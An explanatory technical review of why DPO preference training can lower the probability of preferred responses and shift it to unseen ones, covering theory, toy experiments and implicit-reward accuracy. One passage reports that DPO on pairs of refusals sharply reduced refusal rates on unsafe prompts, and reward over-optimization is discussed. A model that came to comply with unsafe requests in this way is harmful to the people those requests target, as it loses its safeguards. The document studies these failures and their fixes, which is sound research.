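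Razin and colleagues prove that squeezing can't cause displacement in the simplest setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse, where the training data are a single pair of one-token responses and the network's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. In this setting, the preferred response y_w never loses probability, because the upward push on it always offsets the squeezing. Even in case 1 above, where the unseen response gained probability, the preferred response rose from 0.05 to 0.29.

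Displacement becomes possible when training can change the model's internal representation. A language model summarises the text so far in a hidden embedding h and has an output vector W_v for each token v. The logit of v is the inner product of h and W_v. Training on a pair with preferred token w and dispreferred token l moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, which raises the logit of every token whose output vector has a positive inner product with W_w − W_l.

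A one-dimensional example shows how an unseen token can gain probability. Suppose the output vectors of "Never", "No" and "Yes" are −2, −1 and 1, and that annotators prefer "No" to "Never". The difference W_w − W_l is then −1 − (−2) = 1, so h increases. For each unit that h increases, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the unseen "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the output vectors, which raises the logit of "No", so displacement occurs only if the movement of h has the larger effect.

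Razin and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. They used prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt per run. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the tokens that gained probability.

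| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "no", "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | forms of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

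Some of these shifts are harmless, since "yes" with a capital letter or a leading space is a different token. The harmful ones came from pairs of answers with similar meanings, where subtracting one output vector from the other removes most of what they share. Similar results with IPO, and with models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning, show that the effect requires neither the DPO loss nor that fine-tuning. It also occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers, so it doesn't require a large dataset or long responses.

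Other prompts in the dataset can also determine which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues prove, again for one-token responses, that if the hidden embeddings of two prompts have a positive inner product, training on one prompt shifts probability on the other towards the first prompt's preferred response. These inner products were all positive for the prompts they checked. So a response that annotators preferred on one prompt can gain probability on another prompt for which nobody has rated it.

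### Which pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, so lowering the probability of y_l also tends to lower that of y_w. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable. It also replaces a set of coefficients with 1, and most of these coefficients were positive in the paper's checks.

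They tested the score by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different points in the ranking. The preferred responses fell more in probability in groups with higher scores, and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the texts and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls. The score partly reflects length. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response contributes more of them.

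The most serious example concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two answers to each unsafe prompt with each of two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and labelled refusals as preferable to compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO then reduced the refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Where both answers in a pair were refusals, the harmful answer that replaced them was an unseen response.

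Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a term that directly rewards probability on the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also finds that such a term largely suppresses the decline of preferred responses, although it did not test whether they would have declined without the term.

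Once a preferred response starts to lose probability, DPO rarely reverses the decline. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts. With DPO, 99.99% of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch kept losing probability in the second. With the paper's own method, SquaredPO, the share was 10.91%.

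Razin and colleagues can predict which preferred responses will lose probability better than they can predict which responses will gain it. Their formula gives the change in any response's log-probability, but its coefficients can take either sign, so in general they can't use it to tell whether good or bad responses will gain. They consider this an open question.

### Does probability disperse at random?

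Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, propose a more general explanation. They argue that DPO drastically lowers the probability of rejected responses, then degrades into merely suppressing them, and finally disperses probability over unseen responses. Their argument starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to π_w and π_l, the probabilities of the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. The gradient for y_l is larger by a factor of π_w/π_l, so if π_w is 0.5 and π_l is 0.005, it is 100 times as large. As π_l approaches zero, the gradient for y_l goes to infinity and the gradient for y_w goes to zero. They reason that if the two responses share many tokens, the probability of y_w will then fall along with that of y_l, and the lost probability will spread randomly over other responses.

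The imbalance comes mostly from taking gradients with respect to probabilities, when training actually adjusts the network's parameters. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of the same scale, but maintain that the problem persists for whole responses. Shared tokens may well lower the probability of y_w, as Razin and colleagues' similarity score suggests, but the derivation doesn't show that the freed probability spreads at random. Both squeezing and the geometry of output vectors imply that it goes to particular responses.

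The paper illustrates the dispersion with a small network that receives one of four prompts and assigns probabilities to ten responses. Four responses are preferred for some prompt, four are rejected, and two never appear in the data. At the start, each of the eight responses in the data has a probability of 0.12. During DPO, the probabilities of the preferred responses first rise while those of the rejected responses fall. Later, the preferred responses also lose probability, and the two unseen responses gain it.

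The late rise must come from the network's shared weights or from the optimiser, because with independent logits, plain gradient descent and equal starting probabilities, the unseen responses can only lose probability. Yan and colleagues also varied the starting probabilities and found the least dispersion when both the preferred and the rejected responses began at 0.12 rather than 0.02. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's prediction that pushing down improbable responses does the most damage.

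A test with real language models used DPO to train Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems. The preferred solutions came from either the model or the dataset, and the rejected ones from either the model or a weaker model, Qwen. The table gives average log-probabilities per token before and after DPO, and the share of new problems that the model solved with correct working after DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Before DPO, this share was 44.5%.

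| Preferred / rejected solutions | Preferred | Rejected | Solved after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own / own | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 47.5% |
| Dataset / own | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 44.2% |
| Own / Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 44.5% |
| Dataset / Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 46.6% |

Yan and colleagues emphasise that training on the model's own solutions gave the best results and the slowest fall in the probability of rejected solutions. But it was also the only condition in which the preferred solutions became less likely, and this also held for a 13-billion-parameter version. The fall was small, making a typical 300-token solution about half as likely. In the other three conditions the preferred solutions became more likely, so there was no joint decline of the kind that is supposed to move probability to unseen responses.

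How safe a model's own responses are as training data seems to depend on how similar they are to each other. Razin and colleagues also sampled both responses from the model being trained, and this produced the collapse in refusals. When they instead used responses from a range of other models, the preferred responses gained probability and refusals did not collapse. Sampling from the model avoids pushing down improbable text, but it can yield two nearly identical answers, and lowering the probability of one then tends to lower the probability of the other.

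Yan and colleagues' language-model tests don't measure how much probability unseen solutions gained. Razin and colleagues could observe this directly in their experiments with one-word responses, because they could list every possible answer. Longer responses can all be listed only if there are few enough of them, as in the small decision tree on which Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent network.

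## What happened in the toy decision tree?

Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree for their 2024 paper on overoptimization, to check whether DPO-style losses move probability to unseen responses even without a large language model. The tree has 27 possible responses, so they could compute the probability of every one throughout training. A few unseen responses ended up with a substantial share of the probability under all three losses tested (DPO, IPO and SLiC), often while the two compared responses lost probability.

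### How to build the tree

The tree starts in state s₁, and every state offers the same three actions, a₀, a₁ and a₂. From s₁ they lead to s₂, s₃ and s₄. Each of these leads to three more states, so the last level has nine, numbered s₅ to s₁₃. Any action from there ends the episode. A complete route, or trajectory, has three actions, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 trajectories.

The tree represents a language model that writes three-token responses from a vocabulary of three tokens. A state corresponds to the text so far, and an action corresponds to the next token. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its three actions. The policy is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it.

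Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the RNN to reproduce three demonstrations, then trained it on a single preference between two of them.

| Actions | States visited | Fine-tuning | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₁, a₀ | s₁, s₃, s₉ | demonstration | preferred |
| a₀, a₀, a₀ | s₁, s₂, s₅ | demonstration | rejected |
| a₂, a₂, a₂ | s₁, s₄, s₁₃ | demonstration | absent |
| the other 24 | | absent | absent |

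They ran the second stage with DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and repeated DPO at β = 0.1 three more times. The paper doesn't specify the RNN's size, the optimiser or the number of training steps for the tree, so anyone rebuilding the task has to choose them.

The paper also describes the first stage in two ways. The main text mentions fine-tuning on preferred responses, while the appendix lists all three demonstrations, including the one later used as the rejected trajectory. A network fine-tuned only on the preferred trajectory would start with nearly all its probability there, leaving almost no room for that probability to rise. With all three demonstrations, a well-fitted network would give each about one third, so the preferred trajectory's probability could still rise substantially. The appendix is probably more reliable because it lists the exact trajectories.

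### What training could have done

By the null-space argument, one comparison among 27 trajectories leaves 25 free directions. IPO and SLiC both reach zero loss when the odds of the preferred trajectory against the rejected one have grown by a factor of exp(1/β). That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01.

A simpler policy, with three separate logits for each of the 13 states where it chooses an action, serves as a baseline. Because the preferred and rejected trajectories differ in their first action, gradient descent would make nearly all of its changes in s₁, moving the logits for a₁ and a₀ by equal amounts in opposite directions. If each demonstration started with a probability of one third, IPO at β = 0.5 would stop with 67% on the preferred trajectory, 9% on the rejected one and 24% on the third demonstration.

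With separate logits, the preferred trajectory would gain probability from any starting point, as long as the steps are small. Each step raises the probability of a₁ in s₁, a₁ in s₃ and a₀ in s₉, and the trajectory's probability is the product of these three probabilities.

### What the RNN did

The RNN often behaved differently from the baseline. The preferred and rejected trajectories could both lose much of their probability to a few unseen trajectories, and the pattern was similar at all three values of β. Rafailov and colleagues show these results as curves and summarise them in words, but don't give final probabilities. The preferred trajectory cannot lose probability in the baseline, so the likely cause is that the RNN uses the same weights in every state.

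Only a few trajectories gained probability, which fits the explanations based on squeezing and shared representations better than the one Yan and colleagues give. They argue that DPO disperses probability at random over unseen responses, but a random process should have spread it more evenly over 25 trajectories.

DPO was the least consistent of the three. In the main run at β = 0.1, the preferred trajectory appeared to keep substantial probability. But Rafailov and colleagues warn that the DPO curves are very noisy, which is why they added the three repeat runs. They saw similar noise with IPO and SLiC. They attribute the variation to the loss having many solutions, which give different amounts of probability to unseen trajectories.

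This is a reasonable interpretation, though the repeats can't confirm it. With only one preference pair, the order of the training data can't explain why runs differ, which leaves the random starting weights and any instability in the optimiser. If each run also fine-tuned its own network, the reference models differed slightly, so the results could differ even if the loss had a single minimiser. Fixing one reference model and varying only the second stage would separate these possibilities.

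### Movement without a measure of harm

The tree has no true reward, so nothing makes one unseen trajectory better than another. In a real project, annotators could judge whether an unseen response is better or worse than the preferred one. Without such a standard, the experiment can show that probability moves but not that the policy gets worse.

The last action doesn't affect where the episode ends, so the 27 trajectories follow only nine different paths through the states. The unseen trajectories a₁, a₁, a₁ and a₁, a₁, a₂ visit the same states as the preferred one, so moving probability to them would do no harm if quality depended only on the states visited.

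The third demonstration raises a similar difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues count only the two compared trajectories as in-distribution, so this demonstration counts as out-of-distribution even though the network was fine-tuned to produce it. A shift towards it would depart much less from the training data than a shift towards one of the 24 trajectories that appear in neither stage.

Rafailov and colleagues contrast the result with standard RLHF, where an undetermined reward affects the policy less directly. They did not train a reward model on the tree, so the experiment doesn't test that contrast.

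They have good grounds for concluding that the effect is not peculiar to large language models. The tree contains no long texts, contradictory labels or conflict between prompts, yet probability still moved to unseen trajectories. They also consider the tree relevant to language models because preference datasets are small compared with the models trained on them. It is hard to judge how far the analogy holds. The tree's single pair covers about two thirds of the initial probability if fine-tuning succeeded, whereas a pair of long responses covers almost none. But unlike the RNN, which had only one pair, a language model trains on thousands, and comparisons on other prompts can strengthen or counteract what one pair does to the shared weights.

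### A second account, through the values of untried tokens

Besides the null-space argument, Rafailov and colleagues propose an explanation from reinforcement learning. The Q-value of an action is the total reward expected from taking it and acting as well as possible afterwards. Algorithms often estimate it by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. This is called bootstrapping, because one estimate is based on another.

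Bootstrapping is risky when an algorithm learns only from recorded behaviour. The value of the next state depends on all the actions available there, including unrecorded ones, and the estimate for one of those may be far too high. *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a policy can exploit such errors, and that an agent can't correct them without interacting with its environment. The paper uses a learning method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions.

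DPO has no explicit Q-values, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed how to read them off a language model. They treat each token as an action a in a state s, the text so far, and write s′ for the text after adding the token. Three equations then describe the policy that is optimal for a token-level reward r(s,a) with a KL penalty:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

V(s) = β · log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/β)

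Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

After the last token, the term V(s′) drops out. The first equation is just a softmax, so the model's logits, multiplied by β, serve as Q-values. V(s) is the value of the state, and it is a "soft" maximum because every available action contributes to it. Substituting the third equation into the second gives

V(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/β).

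The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so V(s₃) depends on a₀ and a₂ even though the preference data contain only the action a₁ in state s₃. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO, although it trains on fixed data, still in effect queries the model on tokens missing from that data.

The size of β determines how much a single error matters. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 49% each and a third token 2%. None of them leads to any further reward, so the correct value of the state is 0. Nobody has tried the third token, and its estimated future reward is mistakenly 1.

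| β | Estimated value of the state | Probability of the third token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | nearly 100% |

When β is very large, V(s) approaches the average estimate under the reference model, which is 0.02 here. When β is very small, V(s) approaches the highest estimate for any token, however improbable that token is. A smaller β therefore makes V(s) more optimistic and increases the effect of an error about an untried token on earlier states.

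Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why models that fit the preference data well did not reliably give good responses in their language-model experiments. The implicit reward may rank the recorded responses correctly while the Q-values of untried tokens are wrong. But non-identifiability predicts the same mismatch without involving Q-values.

### How far the analogy goes

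The difficulty with this account is that a trained policy does not determine V. *From r to Q* proves that we can change the token rewards to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing the optimal policy or any predicted preference, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a response. One permitted choice is the reward β · log π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s), the implicit reward of a single token. With that choice, Q(s,a) equals β · log π(a|s), and

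V(s) = β · log Σ_a π(a|s) = β · log 1 = 0

in every state. The same policy can thus have a large and optimistic value term under one reward and none at all under another. Calling an estimate too optimistic makes sense only once we have fixed the reward, and the preference data don't fix it.

The DPO loss also has no bootstrapped target. Q-learning computes a target from V(s′) and adjusts Q(s,a) towards it, so an error at one step spreads to earlier ones, which is what makes bootstrapping dangerous. *From r to Q* describes DPO as adjusting a reward for which the current model is already optimal, rather than as training a policy to maximise a reward. The account is still right that the softmax at each position includes the logits of untried tokens, and that training can change those logits without any data to check the result.

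There is some evidence that the token-level reading is meaningful. *From r to Q* used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, then used the model to score two summaries of a post about a job offer. One summary was correct, and the other gave the wrong salary and job level. The implicit rewards of individual tokens changed mainly at the two errors, although the training labels applied only to whole summaries. This is a qualitative example about tokens in plausible summaries, where the model had relevant training data.

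A search experiment in the same paper is more relevant to untried tokens. Beam search extends several promising partial texts at each step, so it finds responses with higher probability than ordinary sampling does. Under the Q-value reading, it looks for responses with a high total reward. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, but keeping more made the summaries far longer and lowered the win rate. The wider search may have found responses that the model overvalued. The experiment doesn't show that bootstrapping caused any overvaluation, and a bias towards length would produce the same result.

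*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) is more sceptical about taking rewards from a generating model. A token's implicit reward depends heavily on the probability the model gives it, but a probable token is not necessarily a good one, especially if training has gone badly. Dividing by the reference model's probability can add uncertainty and produce extreme values. Both problems would be worst for rarely produced tokens, which the bootstrapping account depends on.

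### Why β changed so little

If optimistic values caused the movement in the tree, unseen trajectories should have gained more at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues describe consistent trends across this fifty-fold range, so the tree results don't particularly support the bootstrapping account. These results don't refute it either, because β also changes the size of the gradient and, for IPO and SLiC, the odds at which training can stop.

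Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, give a different reason why a small β might matter. Let ρ be the difference between the log-ratios of y_w and y_l. When training starts, ρ is zero, and for small ρ the loss on a pair is approximately

g(0) + g′(0) · β · ρ + ½ · g″(0) · β² · ρ².

The middle term favours the preferred response, and the last, squared term restrains the policy, much like the regulariser that Guo and colleagues found in the DPO loss. If both responses came from the current policy, the squared term's average gradient would point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. In offline training, the responses come from the reference model or some other fixed source, and the two gradients match less well as the policy moves away from that source.

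Nguyen and colleagues argue that the squared term then raises the probability of responses outside the reference distribution, because one part of its gradient lowers the probabilities of both y_w and y_l. But the other part offsets this on average over the reference model's responses. For pairs drawn from the reference model, half the average of ρ² is the variance of the log-ratios. The squared term therefore does not counteract a decline shared by all the sampled responses, and the same is true of Guo and colleagues' regulariser on recorded pairs. This is a weaker claim than saying that the term causes the decline.

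They illustrated the mismatch with four responses that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 under the reference model and rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. At β = 1 the best policy gives the first response 55%, while at β = 0.05 it gives the second more than 99.9%. They trained policies to match these optima and compared the gradient of the squared term with that of the KL divergence. The two gradients pointed in similar directions when β was large, but the similarity fell quickly as β shrank, and they could even point in opposing directions. The reference model covers all four responses, so the restraint can fail well before the policy produces anything unseen.

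## When is more probability on unseen responses an improvement?

If the best response to a prompt is missing from the preference data, a good training method has to shift probability to it from the compared responses. In the example with responses A, B and C, the best policy under the true rewards raises the unseen C from 20% to 53%. B falls from 30% to 29% even though annotators preferred it to A, so a drop in a preferred response's probability isn't by itself a sign that training failed.

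Any policy that differs from the reference model assigns lower log-probability, on average, to the reference model's responses than the reference model does, because the average log-ratio over those responses is −KL(π_ref ‖ π). *From r to Q* uses this to explain why preferred responses become less likely, assuming that they have the same distribution as the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues think it more realistic that the reference model produced both responses in each pair. The average then covers preferred and rejected responses together, so the preferred ones can gain if the rejected ones lose more.

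When responses are long, unseen responses have almost all of the probability both before and after training, so their total hardly changes. Any improvement in what the model writes must then come from probability moving from worse unseen responses to better ones.

More probability on unseen responses sometimes does improve a model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that preference training can help even when the preferred responses are weak. It also cites experiments by Yao and colleagues in which both responses in a pair were wrong, but the preferred one was closer to the truth. The models still improved at tasks such as writing biographies. They must have learned something from the difference between the two answers that carried over to other answers, because making a wrong answer more likely can't explain those gains.

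### From two responses to a third

Song and colleagues illustrate this kind of extrapolation with three responses. Each response y has two features, φ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(w · φ(y)), where the weights w are the same for all responses. The reference weights are (1, 1), which makes the responses equally likely. The true reward is also a weighted sum of the features. Annotators compare only y₁ and y₂.

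The paper prints the reward weights as (10, 1), which gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1. The best response would then be y₁, which is in the data, and at β = 1 the optimal policy would cut y₃ from 33% to 0.01%. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that y₃ gains probability while both compared responses lose it. The conclusion follows if the weights are (1, 10), which is presumably what Song and colleagues intended.

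| Response | Features | Compared? | Reward | Reference | DPO policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | yes | 5.5 | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | no | 10 | 33.3% | 98.9% |

With unlimited labels, DPO learns a reward for y₂ that is 4.5 higher than the reward for y₁. The features of y₂ lie halfway between those of y₁ and y₃, so a policy of this form must also give y₃ a reward 4.5 higher than that of y₂. Comparing only y₁ and y₂ would normally leave the reward of y₃ relative to the other two undetermined, but here the shared weights fix it.

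The preferred response, y₂, can't gain probability here. If the odds of y₂ against y₁ are t, the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are in the ratio 1 : t : t², and y₂'s share, t/(1 + t + t²), is never more than one third. Even if annotators prefer y₂ only 60% of the time, y₁ falls to 21%, y₂ falls to 32% and y₃ rises to 47%.

Song and colleagues describe this as a form of global coverage. The usual ratio of policy probability to data probability is infinite for y₃, so they replace it with a measure of how well the data cover the features. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common in the data, this measure is 2 for each of them and 10 for y₃. The value for y₃ is finite, but larger because extrapolation is more uncertain.

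### The same comparisons with a bad third response

Suppose the second feature measures how detailed an answer is, so that y₁ is brief, y₂ is moderately detailed and y₃ is exhaustive. People might prefer moderate detail to brevity and still hate exhaustive answers. If the true reward of y₃ is −10 instead of 10, the comparisons between y₁ and y₂ don't change, so DPO produces the same policy.

The next table compares this policy with one that has a separate logit for each response and reaches the same margin by gradient descent. The two policies have the same DPO loss.

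| Policy | Probability of y₃ | Average reward if y₃ is worth 10 | Average reward if y₃ is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 5.5 | −1.2 |
| DPO, shared features | 98.9% | 9.9 | −9.8 |
| DPO, separate logits | 9.4% | 5.9 | 4.0 |

Sharing features nearly doubles the average reward in one case and greatly lowers it in the other. The result depends on whether the true reward also follows the features for responses that were never compared. A few comparisons between y₂ and y₃ would reveal this, but more labels for y₁ and y₂ would not.

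The example has the same geometry as the one with "Never", "No" and "Yes". If training moves only the hidden embedding, the tokens' output vectors correspond to Song and colleagues' features. Preferring "No" to "Never" raises the probability of "Yes" for the same reason that preferring y₂ to y₁ raises that of y₃. Catastrophic displacement and successful extrapolation can therefore come from the same mechanism and differ only in the quality of the response that gains probability.

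### A test with 100 responses

Song and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 responses and 16 features. They drew 99 feature vectors at random, scaled so that the absolute values in each sum to 1, and added the vector (1, 0, 0, …). The reward gives a weight of 5 to the first feature and random weights between −2 and 2 to the rest, so the added response has the highest possible reward, 5. They sampled 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which don't include the best one.

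DPO made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average. A two-stage method with a reward model and a KL penalty gave the same pattern. The truly optimal policy would also shift probability in roughly this way. If the other 99 responses all had rewards near zero, the optimal policy at β = 1 would give the best response a probability of about 60% and cut each of the others from 1% to 0.4%.

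The conditions were ideal for extrapolation because the reward was exactly linear in the policy's features, the compared responses covered all 16 dimensions, and there were 625 comparisons for each weight. The experiment confirms that DPO can find an unseen best response when the policy has the right features, but it doesn't test whether a language model has them.

Song and colleagues' policy formula lacks an exponential. This is probably a misprint, because they remark that DPO's implicit reward is linear in the features here, which is true only if the formula has an exponential. If so, there is still no explanation for why the probability of unseen responses rises in their bandit without shared features.

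### What a guarantee on preference accuracy covers

Statistical learning theory can say how well a policy should rank new pairs. Wills and colleagues bound its contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred response relative to the other. Their Theorem 4 states that

best possible accuracy − accuracy of the policy ≤ √2 · √(excess loss),

where the excess loss is the gap between the policy's average DPO loss on new pairs and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. An excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees an accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the best possible, and 0.01 guarantees one within 14 points.

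Theorem 12 then bounds the excess loss after training on n comparisons. The bound has four parts:

- **Approximation:** how closely a network of the given size can match the best scores. Larger networks reduce this part.
- **Misfit:** how far people's preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model.
- **Complexity:** how easily the network could fit random labels. Larger networks can increase this part.
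- **Chance:** a term proportional to 1/√n.

To measure the misfit, Wills and colleagues take three responses and add up the log-odds that y₁ beats y₂, that y₂ beats y₃ and that y₃ beats y₁. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sum is always zero. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₁ beats y₃, each with log-odds of 1. The order is consistent, but the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no set of scores can reproduce these log-odds. The average of the squared sum, which they call triangle-curl, adds 1/24 of its value to the bound, and a larger network can't remove this part.

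The theorem's bound is loose for realistic datasets. With scores limited to the range from −1 to 1, 170,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the chance term is 0.014. Even if the other three parts were zero, the policy's accuracy could be 17 points below the best possible. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network with limited scores, but ordinary DPO training doesn't limit them.

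A tighter bound would not determine what happens to unseen responses, because the guarantee averages over pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs. In the example with three responses, every such pair consists of y₁ and y₂. The policy with shared features ranks y₁ and y₂ as accurately as possible whether y₃ is worth 10 or −10. The guarantee also doesn't constrain absolute probabilities, since the same policy produces the preferred response only 1.1% of the time. Wills and colleagues caution that high accuracy doesn't establish that a model's responses have improved.

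### How accurate are implicit rewards on new data?

Where the theory's assumptions don't hold, we have to rely on measurement. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained DPO policies and explicit reward models on the same preference data. They tested how often each gave the preferred response a higher reward, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table averages their results over Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Guessing would score 50%.

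| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Helpful and Harmless | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, but its average accuracy was only about three points higher. Accuracy fell by at least ten points on average for both kinds when they were tested on other datasets, so most of the drop occurs whichever reward is used.

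These datasets differ in both prompts and responses. To isolate the effect of new responses, Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a further-trained version of it, and had GPT-4 annotate them. The implicit reward of a Gemma-2B model again did worse than the explicit one. The implicit reward did better in some other tests. On RewardBench, a collection of difficult test pairs, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored 60.1% and the explicit one 56.3% when trained on Chatbot Arena. When trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored lower, at 63.8% compared with 69.4%.

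An implicit reward of this quality can still guide further training. Lin and colleagues sampled eight new responses per prompt from a DPO-trained Gemma-2B, used either the implicit or the explicit reward to pick the best and worst, and trained the model on those pairs. After two rounds, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the explicit one. So the implicit reward contained some useful information about responses outside the original data, but less than the explicit reward.

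A newer test gives a similar ranking. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote prompts that each call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers, and checked whether rewards scored the matching response above the others. The implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO was correct in 55.4% of pairs, against 62.7% for an explicit reward model built on the same base model. With four responses to choose from, the implicit reward was correct 31.1% of the time and the explicit one 39.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The benchmark tests style, so it may not reflect how well either reward identifies a correct or harmless answer.

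### Why wording matters so much

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how the two rewards use a response's words. An explicit reward model applies one set of weights to its hidden representation of the whole response. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so they get similar rewards even if they share no words. The implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for individual tokens, so it depends much more on the exact wording.

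They prove an extreme version for one-token responses, assuming that training leaves the hidden representations fixed. DPO then never changes the output vector of a token that appears in no pair. Any two such tokens keep equal implicit rewards, so accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if the hidden representations separate good from bad. In this setting, DPO behaves like the policy with separate logits described above, and the explicit reward model behaves like Song and colleagues' policy with shared features. The result is specific to new responses. Under similar conditions, Im and Li proved that implicit rewards can generalise to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

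The ranking can reverse when responses are longer. Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one word lowers that of its alternatives in the same position, including words that a paraphrase would use, and lowering the probability of a rejected word raises that of its alternatives.

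This experiment used the same eight responses for every prompt, which probably exaggerates the effect. When Ren and Sutherland trained on 5,000 varied pairs, paraphrases of the preferred response lost less probability than paraphrases of the rejected one, so the implicit reward moved in the right direction.

Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two ordinary datasets, UltraFeedback and the mathematics set RewardMATH.

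| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same dataset | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrased or translated responses | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | same dataset | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics in a different form | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

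The implicit reward was much worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same, and better when a model trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. These results only partly agree with those of Lin and colleagues, who found no consistent gap on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The two groups used different models, so we can't predict from either set of figures how large the gap will be for another model.

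DPO+SFT and DPOP try to stop the preferred response from losing probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that both lost more implicit-reward accuracy than the alternatives on UltraFeedback and two datasets that were not part of training. This fits the view that some of the decline in the preferred response's probability is useful, although the methods also differ in other ways.

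### Ranking a response without writing it

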